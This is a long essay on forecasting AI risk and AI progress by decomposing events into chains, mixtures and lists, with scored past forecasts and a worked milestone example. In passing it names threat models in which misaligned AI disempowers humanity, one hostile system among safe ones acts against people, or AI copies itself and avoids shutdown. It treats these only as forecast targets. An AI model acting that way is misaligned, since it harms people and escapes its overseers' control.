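In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Alex Bates asked what happens to a chain of steps when each one is very uncertain, as when a forecaster gives a step 40% but thinks the right figure could be anything from 5% to 90%. The essay was an entry to a contest run by the Future Fund, a charitable funder, and adapted a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had developed.

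Bates surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk with questions modelled on Carlsmith's premises, but dropped the 2070 deadline and assumed that AGI is invented. Multiplying the average answers gives an 18.7% chance of catastrophe from an out-of-control AGI. Asked directly, the same people averaged 23.2%. Among the 14 who described themselves as experts, the multiplied estimate was 29.6% and the direct one 39.1%.

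Direct estimates were again higher, by a quarter to a third. But the 18.7% comes from multiplying the respondents' average answers for each step, which can be misleading. Among the reviewers of Carlsmith's report, the average of the individual products was twice the product of the average answers. If Bates's respondents were similar, their individual products could average as much as their direct estimates or more.

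Bates then used the spread of answers at each step to produce a range of possible risks, and reported a best estimate of 1.6%. By this calculation, the true risk is more likely than not below 3%, because a very low probability at any one step is enough to make the whole product low.

A small example clarifies what the 1.6% means. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent steps, and the true chance of each is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9.

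| Steps with a true chance of 0.9 | How likely | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/8 | 0.1% |
| One | 3/8 | 0.9% |
| Two | 3/8 | 8.1% |
| All three | 1/8 | 72.9% |

Half of the possible worlds have a risk below 1%, but the average risk across all of them is 12.5%, the same figure a forecaster gets by assigning each step 50% and multiplying. When the steps are independent, uncertainty about them changes the spread of possible risks but not their average. By the law of total probability, that average is the correct forecast.

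If the steps in Bates's survey were independent, the average risk would be 18.7%, not 1.6%. The lower figure describes the typical world, so it is a poor guide for anyone who has to bet on the outcome or insure against it. Bates says averages are misleading here, and they do hide how unevenly the risk is spread. If most of it is in an eighth of the possible worlds, finding out early whether we live in one of them would help a lot. The essay recommends more research on that, and suggests that the difficulty of alignment is the most useful question.

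The method also depends on the steps being independent. In the example, if the probabilities of all three steps are high together or low together, half of the worlds have a risk of 72.9% and the other half 0.1%, and the average rises from 12.5% to 36.5%. Bates acknowledged that some survey questions were ambiguous, that respondents couldn't give a range, and that the wording left unclear whether they should allow for other disasters happening first.

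### Bentham's Bulldog and the five stages

The argument returned after Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. A philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog reviewed the book and put the chance that misaligned AI will kill or disempower everyone at 2.6%. The figure comes from five ways in which humanity might escape, each judged on the assumption that the earlier ones have failed:

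- Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents (10%).
- Ordinary training produces AI that is safe enough (70%).
- Researchers find better methods that solve the problem (70%).
- A frightening near miss leads people to shut the technology down (60%).
- Superintelligent AI turns out to be unable to defeat humanity (20%).

The chance that all five fail is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or 2.6%. Bentham's Bulldog anticipated the charge of a multiple-stage fallacy and replied that the stages were explicitly conditional, and that people also make the opposite mistake when they forget to multiply the probabilities of the many things an argument needs. On this view, Silver's stages were different because a candidate who got through the first three would very probably get through the others.

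Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Soares also works, replied that saying a probability "is conditional" doesn't make it so. Harms's best point is about Bentham's Bulldog's remark that taking "the outside view" on each step leaves a lot of uncertainty about the whole argument. An outside view is a general impression from similar cases, but few cases resemble the very particular world of a late stage in a chain. To illustrate the problem, Harms split the next hundred years into a hundred stages and gave humanity a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence in each one. Each estimate seems cautious, but together they imply a 63% chance that AI kills everyone.

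Multiplying steps makes whichever outcome they lead to look unlikely, so the problem also affects pessimistic estimates. A list of everything that has to go right for humanity to survive will produce a high risk estimate as easily as Bentham's Bulldog's list produced a low one. Soares asked for such a list in the review of Carlsmith's report, and would need to answer the same three objections.

The five-stage estimate may not adjust enough for the failure of earlier stages. If ordinary training fails to make AI safe, that is evidence that the problem is hard, so better methods are less likely to solve it. If those fail too, AI companies have probably been moving fast and taking risks, which makes a timely shutdown less likely. Lowering the chance that better methods work from 70% to 50%, and the chance of a shutdown from 60% to 40%, raises the estimate from 2.6% to 6.5%. Bentham's Bulldog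 may have made these adjustments already, but giving ordinary training and better methods the same 70% chance of success suggests otherwise.

Harms also listed routes that the stages miss. People could use a perfectly obedient AI to kill everyone, which Bentham's Bulldog had counted separately at 8%. One hostile system among many safe ones might be enough. Humans might gradually lose control through competition with machines, without any moment that looks like a near miss.

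Part of the dispute was about what one stage meant. Bentham's Bulldog had described ordinary training as RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Harms argued that developers might not even use RLHF to build superintelligence. A reader then pointed out that the blogger had probably meant current safety methods in general, and Harms conceded that much of the section making this argument might miss its target. On the broader reading, it is unclear where ordinary training ends and better methods begin, so it is also unclear what the second 70% assumes has already failed.

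A commenter on *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, the same post on another forum, thought 2.6% was quite ordinary because the median answer in a large survey of AI experts was 5%. The 2.6% comes from multiplying five steps, while the survey median, about twice as high, comes from thousands of direct estimates. Among Carlsmith's nine reviewers, the estimates of the forecaster who updates and the one who doesn't also differed by a factor of two.

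## How AI forecasts have fared against events

Carlsmith's forecast runs to 2070 and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's to 2043, so nobody can score either yet. Many shorter-range forecasts about AI have reached their target dates, and nearly all of them were direct estimates. The main exception is the model behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of fast AI progress whose authors have since graded some of its predictions.

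### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected forecasts from 169 domain experts and superforecasters in 2022. By 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to what AI systems later achieved. MATH, MMLU and QuALITY are benchmarks that test competition mathematics, general knowledge and comprehension of long texts, respectively.

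| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

If we treat each row as a yes-or-no question, the experts' Brier score is 0.58 and the superforecasters' is 0.82, both worse than the 0.25 they would get by assigning every question a 50% probability.

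The institute chose these four results to illustrate how fast AI had moved, so the results exaggerate how badly people forecast in general. Across all the resolved questions, superforecasters and experts working in their own fields were almost equally accurate. Both groups underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50.

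Individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The median of the group's forecasts was more accurate by about one standard deviation, but it did not clearly beat the trend rule. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. Still, even if breaking a forecast into scenarios makes it more accurate than a direct estimate, it may not beat the trend rule.

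### The expert panel's forecasts

In August and September 2025, LEAP (2025) asked 277 experts how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem. The Millennium Prize problems are seven famous questions in mathematics, each with a million-dollar prize. The median expert gave a 20% chance by 2030, according to a summary by Bazir, and 60% by 2040, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025).

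A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, was found with AI in November 2026. The 20% forecast for 2030 therefore has a Brier score of 0.64, and the 2040 forecast has a score of 0.16. The timing was more surprising than the first score suggests. An expert who spread the 20% evenly over the years to the end of 2030 would have given only about a 5% chance to a proof by November 2026. One such event doesn't prove bad calibration, since events given a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty.

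A stricter Metaculus question, *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), requires an AI system to work independently and a journal to publish the proof after peer review. Its 17 forecasters gave this a 26.5% chance of happening before 2030. That is higher than the panel's probability for the looser event, which must be at least as likely. The two groups were different people, possibly answering at different times, so nobody contradicted themselves. But the mismatch shows that comparing a decomposed forecast from one group with a direct forecast from another can mislead.

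The panel was also too cautious about a mathematics benchmark. Only 23% of its experts predicted that AI would saturate FrontierMath, a collection of very hard problems, by the end of 2030. In September 2026, OpenAI reported in its *GPT-6 Astra* announcement that the model scored 98% on the benchmark's hardest tier.

Its forecasts of software ability are harder to score. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon". *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that the model completes at a given success rate. A model with an 80% horizon of three hours is expected to complete 80% of tasks that take a human expert three hours.

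When the panel answered in April and May 2026, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, while superforecasters expected 3.5 and the public 3. Before the survey closed, METR measured the Mythos preview's 80% horizon at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that by November GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that horizons were doubling every 3.6 months. If the work week is a 50% horizon, as METR's headline figures usually are, the 80% horizon is shorter. GPT-5's 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon was 25 minutes, a ratio of 5.5. At that ratio, a 50% horizon of 40 hours would mean an 80% horizon of about 7 hours. Extrapolating from Mythos in May at the 3.6-month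 doubling time gives about 11 hours. Both estimates are at least double the panel's forecast for the end of 2026. The experts had put even odds on an 8-hour horizon by 2030.

### A moving yardstick

Some of the apparent forecasting error comes from the measurements themselves. In January 2026 METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks, which raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55% and lowered those for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%. Estimates above 16 hours were still unreliable, so METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present that update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and add that measurement is becoming more difficult.

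ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% regardless of how the analysis handled uncertainty in human completion times. The horizons themselves were much less certain, and a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A forecast of a growth rate is therefore easier to score than a forecast of a level.

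A tenfold increase in the length of tasks AI can complete is harder at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was thus much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, but a forecaster who extended the early trend in a straight line assumed the two steps were equally hard.

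These problems affect individual forecasters too. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast a median 50% horizon of 24 hours for the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. By March, when METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, Cotra (2026) judged the forecast much too low in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. METR's uncertainty range for that model, 5.3 to 66 hours, was wider than Cotra's forecast range. A 40-hour work week is about Cotra's 80th percentile, so the outcome was high but within what the forecast allowed.

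In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, experts underestimated it less, and only the heads of AI companies were somewhat too optimistic.

### The model behind "AI 2027"

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. They later added a note that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. The median can be later than the most likely year because the forecasts also give some probability to much later dates.

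The story rested on a numerical model of when AI would become a superhuman coder. One version extrapolated the trend in METR's time horizon to the length that such a coder would need. The other estimated when AI would master a set of research-engineering tasks, then added the time needed to close each of several gaps between those tasks and real work. This second version resembles a chain of probabilities, except that it adds durations instead of multiplying probabilities.

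In June 2025 the forum writer titotal published a long critique. Its main target was the assumption that each doubling of the horizon might take 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, then n doublings take

45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months

The model assumes that each doubling of task length takes less time than the last. Ten doublings take 29 months and twenty take 40, although twenty lead to tasks a thousand times as long as ten do. The model reaches any required task length within 45 months. With a constant doubling time, ten doublings would take 45 months and twenty would take 90. Because the doubling times shrink, the starting point and the required task length hardly affect the date. A breakdown can look as if it draws on many judgments when one of them determines the answer.

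titotal also objected that a graph the authors had shared did not match their model. They agreed that it contained an error, and the error changes the score. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that METR's 80% horizon had grown at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the published curve. That curve had reached 4 hours by the end of 2025. In August 2025, when GPT-5 managed 25 minutes, a commenter on *tdko's Shortform* (2025) called the gap strong evidence against the model. Mythos passed 3 hours the following May, so the curve was early by about half a year.

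Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that progress was about 65% of the scenario's pace across all the numerical predictions for 2025. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories gave 75%. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, was 74.5% in mid-2025, compared with the scenario's prediction of 85%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. A preliminary update in July 2026 raised the overall estimate from 65% to 75%.

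### Three methods that agreed

A new model has since replaced the original, and its forecast dates have shifted. In the first months of 2026, Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder", the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AI, went from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gives three reasons. METR had revised its time-horizon measure, and new models had kept to the fast trend. Kokotajlo had also lowered the assumed doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and the horizon required for full coding automation from 3 years to 1.

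That second input was a weakness, because nobody knows which horizon corresponds to replacing engineers. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) therefore added two other ways to set it, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up coding. For a simple form of the uplift method, Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was currently 2, that uplift minus 1 doubled every 5 months, and that the required uplift was 20. Uplift minus 1 must then grow from 1 to 19, so it needs log₂ 19 ≈ 4.25 doublings, which take about 21 months and give a date of May 2028.

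The forecast date is sensitive to the starting uplift. A METR study measured uplifts between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thought these were too low. Starting from 1.2 would put the date a year later, in about May 2029.

All three methods gave similar dates, which Lifland and colleagues found somewhat encouraging as a sign of robustness. Three months later, in November, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. On a logarithmic scale, that would mean AI alone sped up progress by a factor of 2^0.8, or about 1.7. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that even Kokotajlo's version of the August model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026. The original scenario had placed that speed-up five months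 later than METR's estimate implies.

The three methods that agreed in August differed only in how they set one input, the amount of effective computing power needed for an automated coder. They all then used the same model of how AI speeds up research. Agreement between decompositions is evidence only about the parts they don't share, so the August agreement was not evidence about the speed-up, which was the subject of the surprise.

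The 4% is not a properly scored forecast, though. METR would not have been surprised by any overall acceleration between 1.3 and 3 times, and at 1.3 the same calculation gives an AI-driven factor of only 1.2. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations.

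Lifland and colleagues now expect an AI that outperforms the best human researchers to arrive in 2027. In August, Kokotajlo gave even odds that one would arrive before 2029. So the *AI 2027* scenario predicted faster progress than occurred in 2025, and its authors' later, more elaborate model then predicted slower progress than occurred. This record doesn't suggest that building a forecast from parts consistently makes it too early or too late.

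### The ten steps, three years on

None of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's ten steps has come true or failed, but recent events give evidence about some of them. The first, inventing the algorithms for transformative AGI by 2043, looks more likely than the 60% they gave it, because a model can now finish week-long software tasks. But Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the daily work of the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

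The second step requires AI to learn faster than people do, and their doubts concerned skills that take long practice in the real world. Recent evidence partly supports them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that AI has improved fastest at coding and mathematics, where a computer can check each attempt, and more slowly where success is ill-defined or takes long to confirm. When METR had models design new evaluations, its staff judged none of them useful.

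The third step requires running costs below $25 an hour, or less than $1,000 for a task that takes a person 40 hours. It may soon be clear whether that is achievable for software tasks, but the step covers nearly all work.

Wars, pandemics and depressions have not derailed AI so far. If those dangers were spread evenly over twenty years, three years without a derailment would raise the chance of avoiding all of them from 60% to about 65%. The chance of avoiding derailment by regulation could fall, however. Lifland and colleagues responded to the faster progress by calling for an industry-wide pause, so success at the early steps may lower the odds of a later step, as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had argued.

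Progress in software can raise the forecast only so much, because even if the first three steps were certain, the other seven would still multiply to 10%. Anyone who thinks fast progress has refuted the forecast also has to disagree with its estimates for robots, chip factories or the risk of disruption.

### Why the record can't rank the methods

People have hardly ever forecast the same AI milestone both directly and in parts, then seen the outcome. The superforecasters who answered Carlsmith's questions both ways will have to wait until 2070 for the outcome. The other evidence comes from comparing forecasts made by different people, on different questions and at different dates.

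Fast AI progress also makes whichever method gives higher forecasts look more accurate. Listing alternative ways to reach a milestone tends to raise a forecast, while breaking it into a chain of likely steps tends to lower it. After 2025 and 2026, lists would therefore have looked better than chains, whether or not either method improved anyone's judgment. On the tournament's climate questions, higher forecasts would have been less accurate.

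The outcomes are linked, too. If the difference in score between two methods has a correlation r between any two questions, then n questions carry as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. With r = 0.5, the four AI results in the tournament count as 1.6. With r = 0.1, no number of questions can count as more than 10, because one unexpectedly fast year moves them all together. And most of what has resolved is benchmark scores, which are closer to a trend line than a milestone such as AGI is.

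### An experiment that would settle it

A proper test would give each forecaster a mixture of methods, assigned at random question by question, so that differences between people and between questions cancel out. It needs three conditions with the same time limit and the same background material:

- The forecaster studies the question and gives a direct estimate.
- The forecaster judges each part of a breakdown that somebody else has written in advance, and a computer combines the answers.
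- The forecaster judges the parts and then gives a fresh direct estimate without seeing the computer's answer.

If the third condition does as well as the second, and both beat the first, the benefit comes from thinking about the parts rather than from the arithmetic. The organisers should publish the breakdowns and the scoring rule before any question resolves, and score trend extrapolation alongside the human forecasters.

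The number of outcomes would limit such a test more than the number of forecasters, because language models could easily supply more forecasts but not more outcomes. In the earlier example, telling a forecast of 0.255 from one of 0.15 took about 275 independent questions. If 40 AI questions resolve every quarter and the score differences within a quarter have a correlation of 0.05, the requirement rises by a factor of 1 + 39 × 0.05, or 2.95, to about 810 questions, which would take about five years to resolve. Mixing in questions about energy, medicine and politics might lower the correlation to 0.01, which would shorten the test to under two and a half years.

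Even then, the result would apply only to questions that resolve within a few years. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-term risks, so it gives little guidance on whose distant forecasts to trust. As an easier first step, the organisers could now ask forecasters for new estimates of the tournament's next questions, which resolve in 2030, both directly and in parts. That would give them their first matched set of scores in about four years. One of these questions is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave that 1% and domain experts 9%.

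## How to build a decomposition

An experiment that could rank the methods by accuracy would take years, but people are forecasting AI milestones now. The procedure below uses the number computed from the parts as a second estimate to compare with the direct one, because the experiments don't show that either is reliably more accurate when the answer is a probability.

1. Write down a direct estimate before listing any parts. Tetlock's experts gave probabilities for Canada that added up to 158% after a scenario exercise, and a forecaster with no earlier number can't notice such a rise.
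2. Choose the form that fits the event. A mixture suits a milestone that depends on one large uncertainty, such as the speed of AI progress, and it beat direct estimates in the experiments with business students. A chain suits steps that nobody can skip, and a list suits routes that exclude one another.
3. Use few parts, make them exclusive, and add a remainder for everything unnamed. Estimate the remainder first, because students and mechanics gave "all other problems" too little when a fault tree left out causes.
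4. Split the event where base rates or data exist. On almanac questions, decomposition mostly helped when people found the parts easier to estimate than the whole.
5. Describe the event and its complement in equal detail. Five ways to succeed call for about five ways to fail, since people who judge listed cases one by one usually give them too much probability in total.
6. Before judging a conditional probability, describe the world in which the condition holds, including what else would probably be true there. For the reviewers of Carlsmith's report, updating later premises on earlier ones doubled the combined estimate.
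7. Estimate the complement separately, preferably on another day, and subtract it from 1. When Yuan and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 about an event and its opposite in separate conversations, the two probabilities typically missed 100% by about 22 points.
8. Change the partition and judge the parts again. If the answer moves, some of it came from the categories, because people drift towards equal shares.
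9. Let a computer combine the parts, then reconcile the result with the direct estimate. In Potash's tests on language models, a large gap between the two was a sign that the direct estimate was far off, although the calculation was not reliably better.

Researchers have given language models similar advice. The decomposition prompt in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* specifies components that are independent or nearly so. Independent components are easier to judge, but AI milestones rarely break down that way. Bosse and colleagues told their model to use sub-question forecasts if they helped, but not to anchor on them too much.

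### How well the evidence supports each step

Experiments best support splitting an event into parts for which data exist, though most of these experiments involved quantities, not probabilities. Experiments on probability judgments also give some support to using a mixture and reconciling the estimates.

Three other steps are estimating the remainder first, lining up equal lists and trying a second partition. Experiments have established the errors these steps are meant to correct, but nobody has shown that any of the steps makes a forecast of a real event more accurate.

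The remaining three steps (recording the direct estimate first, describing the world behind each condition, and estimating the complement) rest mainly on reasoning. The complement is a second measurement of the same belief, so averaging the two should cancel some noise, though the complement may be the worse measurement. Yuan and colleagues' training method cut the Brier score by 20% on questions about the opposite event and by about 9% on the original questions, so GPT-5.1's answers to the reversed wording had more error to remove. The original wording therefore deserves somewhat more weight, at least for language models.

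Nobody has tested the nine steps together.

### Which scenarios are worth separating

Each additional scenario requires two more judgments, so a forecaster should separate two scenarios only if knowing which one is coming would change the forecast. In *Conditional Trees*, a report for the Forecasting Research Institute, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tried out a way of finding such distinctions. A conditional tree is a diagram of possible events, each of which changes the probability of later events and of a final outcome.

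The researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI or existential risk and 3 superforecasters for about an hour each. Each interviewee first gave a direct estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They then named events that had at least a 10% chance of happening by about 2030 and would raise that estimate a lot. They picked the best one and gave a new estimate supposing it had happened. Most then repeated the exercise for two later dates, assuming the earlier events had happened. The researchers turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions.

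Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each question and about 20 minutes on each of a shorter list. McCaslin and colleagues ranked the questions by value of information, the amount by which a forecaster expects the answer to change their belief. For a question c and a final outcome U, the method described in their appendix is

VOI = P(c) × D(P(U | c), P(U)) + P(not c) × D(P(U | not c), P(U))

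where D measures how far a new probability a is from an old probability b:

D(a, b) = a log₂(a/b) + (1 − a) log₂((1 − a)/(1 − b))

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measured here in bits. The weights P(c) and P(not c) matter because a shocking event that almost certainly won't happen tells the forecaster little on average. The most anyone can learn about U is the answer itself, which is worth

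−P(U) log₂ P(U) − (1 − P(U)) log₂(1 − P(U))

Dividing the first quantity by this maximum gives the share of the uncertainty that the question is expected to remove.

Take the earlier question about next year's benchmark scores. A yes, which has a 0.48 chance, would raise the milestone from 0.255 to 0.33, and a no would lower it to 0.19. Using unrounded numbers, the two values of D are 0.0198 and 0.0190, so the value of information is

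0.48 × 0.0198 + 0.52 × 0.0190 = 0.019 bits

A question could remove at most 0.819 bits of uncertainty about the milestone, and the benchmark question would remove about 2% of that. The same calculation can be used to decide which of the slow, moderate and rapid progress scenarios to keep separate. The table also includes an election in which the forecaster gives each party a 50% chance of winning. The forecaster puts the probability of the milestone at 0.27 if one party wins and 0.24 if the other does.

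| What the forecaster would learn | Share of the uncertainty removed |
|---|---|
| Whether progress is slow, moderate or rapid | 24% |
| Whether progress is rapid or anything slower | 20% |
| Whether progress is slow or anything faster | 10% |
| Next year's benchmark result | 2% |
| The winner of the election | 0.1% |

Most of the decomposition's benefit comes from separating moderate from rapid progress. Merging the slow and moderate scenarios would lose little, while splitting every scenario by the election result would double the number of conditional forecasts with almost no gain.

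### Informativeness is not accuracy

On average, the interview questions about 2030 were nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms (p = .025). For questions about 2050 to 2070, the ratio was eleven, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = .10). The comparison favored the interview questions because most of them had already passed a screening for informativeness, whereas the platform questions were chosen for popularity.

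Much of the advantage also came from one forecaster. The top question for 2030 asked whether AI systems would shut large numbers of people out of their bank accounts, elections, travel, the internet, housing or jobs. One superforecaster gave this a 0.5% chance, but said that if it happened, they would raise their probability of extinction from 0.1% to 10%. By the formula, the question would remove 25% of that person's uncertainty. The average for all eight forecasters was 3.55%, so the other seven averaged about 0.5%. Without that one answer, the ninefold advantage would be closer to sixfold.

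The calculation uses only the forecaster's own probabilities, so it doesn't check whether they are right. If the jump from 0.1% to 10% is unjustified, the question is still rated just as informative, but the updated forecast is wrong. McCaslin and colleagues say they don't know whether people make conditional forecasts accurately. Their forecasters often gave incoherent conditional forecasts at first, with P(U | c) × P(c) larger than P(U), and the survey prompted them to revise.

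*CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing whether informative questions help. Eight language models each proposed one short-term question for each of 293 prediction markets, and the researchers measured how far the market price moved when the answer came out. For questions from the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, the price moved by an average of 0.016 bits, compared with 0.007 bits at a random moment. When the researchers gave three other models those questions with their answers, the models' Brier score for the original markets improved from 0.198 to 0.176.

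Questions that scored higher usually improved the forecasts more. GPT-5.4's questions were an exception, scoring almost as well as the second-best model's but improving the forecasts only modestly. Many of them were about announcements and statements of intent, which moved prices but were not strong evidence about the outcome.

Small differences in wording mattered too. For a market on whether any of the jewels stolen from the Louvre would be returned by the end of the year, a question about whether the police would identify or arrest a suspect captured 0.135 bits. A nearly identical question that also required charges captured 0.002 bits, because the charges came four days after the arrests, when the price had already moved.

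The wording of a scenario can reverse the direction of an update, which the value of information doesn't show. In one Forecasting Research Institute study, experts thought extinction much more likely if AI had locked people out of important services than if it hadn't. This surprised a reader of the institute's summary, since such a shock might also push governments to act. The institute replied that only four to six experts had answered each question, and that in another of its studies, a largely overlapping group would have lowered its estimate of the risk after AI disasters that killed many people. A forecaster who uses "a warning shot happens" as a scenario needs to specify what kind of event counts.

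Even good questions about the near future may reveal little about a distant event. In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute had 22 people who disagreed about AI risk spend eight weeks looking for questions that divided them and would resolve by 2030. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The researchers expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between the two sides. They hadn't asked how the questions were correlated, so nobody could add up the effects of several questions.

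McCaslin and colleagues dealt with correlation by using a scenario mixture, asking seven superforecasters about all sixteen combinations of answers to four questions. A spreadsheet showed each forecaster the overall probability that their answers implied. The average probability of extinction was 0.94%, up from 0.25% in the survey some months earlier. Two of the seven had roughly quadrupled their overall estimates in the meantime. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that recent events or thinking through scenarios may explain the change, but nobody can tell which without a comparison group.

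### One milestone from start to finish

Suppose a forecaster in December 2026 wants the probability that an AI system will reach a milestone before the end of 2030. The system must do six months of a postdoctoral biologist's work by controlling ordinary laboratory robots, and most of a panel of seven biologists, named in advance, must judge the results at least as good as a person's. The forecaster's probabilities are invented, and many come from the running example.

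The forecaster first estimates the milestone's probability directly, at 0.15. Two days later, the forecaster lists ways the milestone could fail, such as clumsy robots, a model that is ready too late for a six-month test, or no company willing to pay for one, and estimates a 0.80 chance of failure. This implies a 0.20 chance of success. The forecaster then averages the two estimates, giving slightly more weight to the one from the original wording, and gets 0.17.

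This milestone depends on the speed of AI progress, so the forecaster builds the mixture from the three scenarios in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of economists. In the slow scenario, AI writes literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student. In the moderate one, automated laboratories make rapid advances in solar cells. In the rapid one, AI researchers do years of work in months or days. An ability counts only if the AI is as cheap and reliable as a person. The three scenarios cover every possible outcome for 2030, so the forecaster doesn't need a fourth for anything left over.

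The weights (0.3, 0.5 and 0.2) and the chances of reaching the milestone (0.05, 0.2 and 0.7) come from the running example, so the total is again 0.255. The chance under rapid progress is only 0.7 because the necessary abilities might still arrive too late for the test.

The forecaster then changes the partition, asking only whether progress will be rapid or slower, and gives rapid progress 0.25 instead of 0.2. If the pull towards equal shares explains the whole difference, the two answers are enough to estimate its strength. With p for the forecaster's own view and λ for its weight,

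λp + (1 − λ)/3 = 0.2 and λp + (1 − λ)/2 = 0.25

The solution is λ = 0.7 and p = 0.14. Removing the same pull from all three weights gives 0.29, 0.57 and 0.14, and the mixture falls to 0.23. The correction is sensitive to small changes in the answers. If the second answer had been 0.23 instead of 0.25, the weight on rapid progress would have been 0.17 instead of 0.14. As an outside check, the economists' average weights give a mixture of 0.21.

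A chain splits the same milestone into three steps. Some company builds a much larger data centre in time (0.8), a training run there produces a model that can do the biologist's work (0.45), and the model passes the six-month test before the deadline (0.3). The product is 0.11, less than half of the mixture's first answer.

A chain that gives a much lower probability than a mixture suggests that the forecaster estimated the later steps without assuming the earlier ones. In the world where the data centre exists, investors have kept paying, power and chips haven't run short, and earlier models have presumably been good enough to justify the cost. The forecaster puts the chance of a capable model in that world at 0.6. The original 0.45 was close to the chance of getting both the data centre and the model (0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48), so multiplying it by 0.8 counted the risk to the data centre twice.

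The third step had a similar problem. A system can pass the test only if somebody builds one that can do the work, so the unconditional chance of passing is just the probability of the milestone. The forecaster's 0.3 was somewhere between that probability and the correct conditional probability. The forecaster says 0.5 when assuming that a capable model exists and that a company is eager to show it off. The product is now 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.24.

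If nobody builds the data centre in the first step, better algorithms might still give the milestone a 10% chance, which adds 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. The other two steps are necessary, since a system that passes the test has to be able to do the work. The total is 0.26.

Without the rapid scenario, the original mixture would give 0.115/0.8, or about 0.14, close to the forecaster's direct estimate of 0.15. The forecaster had probably pictured ordinary progress and left out the rapid scenario, which is less likely but gives the milestone its highest probability.

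| Method | First answer | After diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Direct estimate | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| Scenario mixture | 0.255 | 0.23 |
| Chain | 0.11 | 0.26 |

The forecaster changes a number only after naming a specific error, and writes down the new number before recalculating the product. Otherwise, it would be easy to keep revising the steps until every method agreed.

The mixture and the chain now nearly agree, but this is weak confirmation because the same person's view of AI progress shaped both. The forecaster therefore counts them as one estimate, 0.245, and averages it with the direct estimate of 0.17 to get a final forecast of 0.21.

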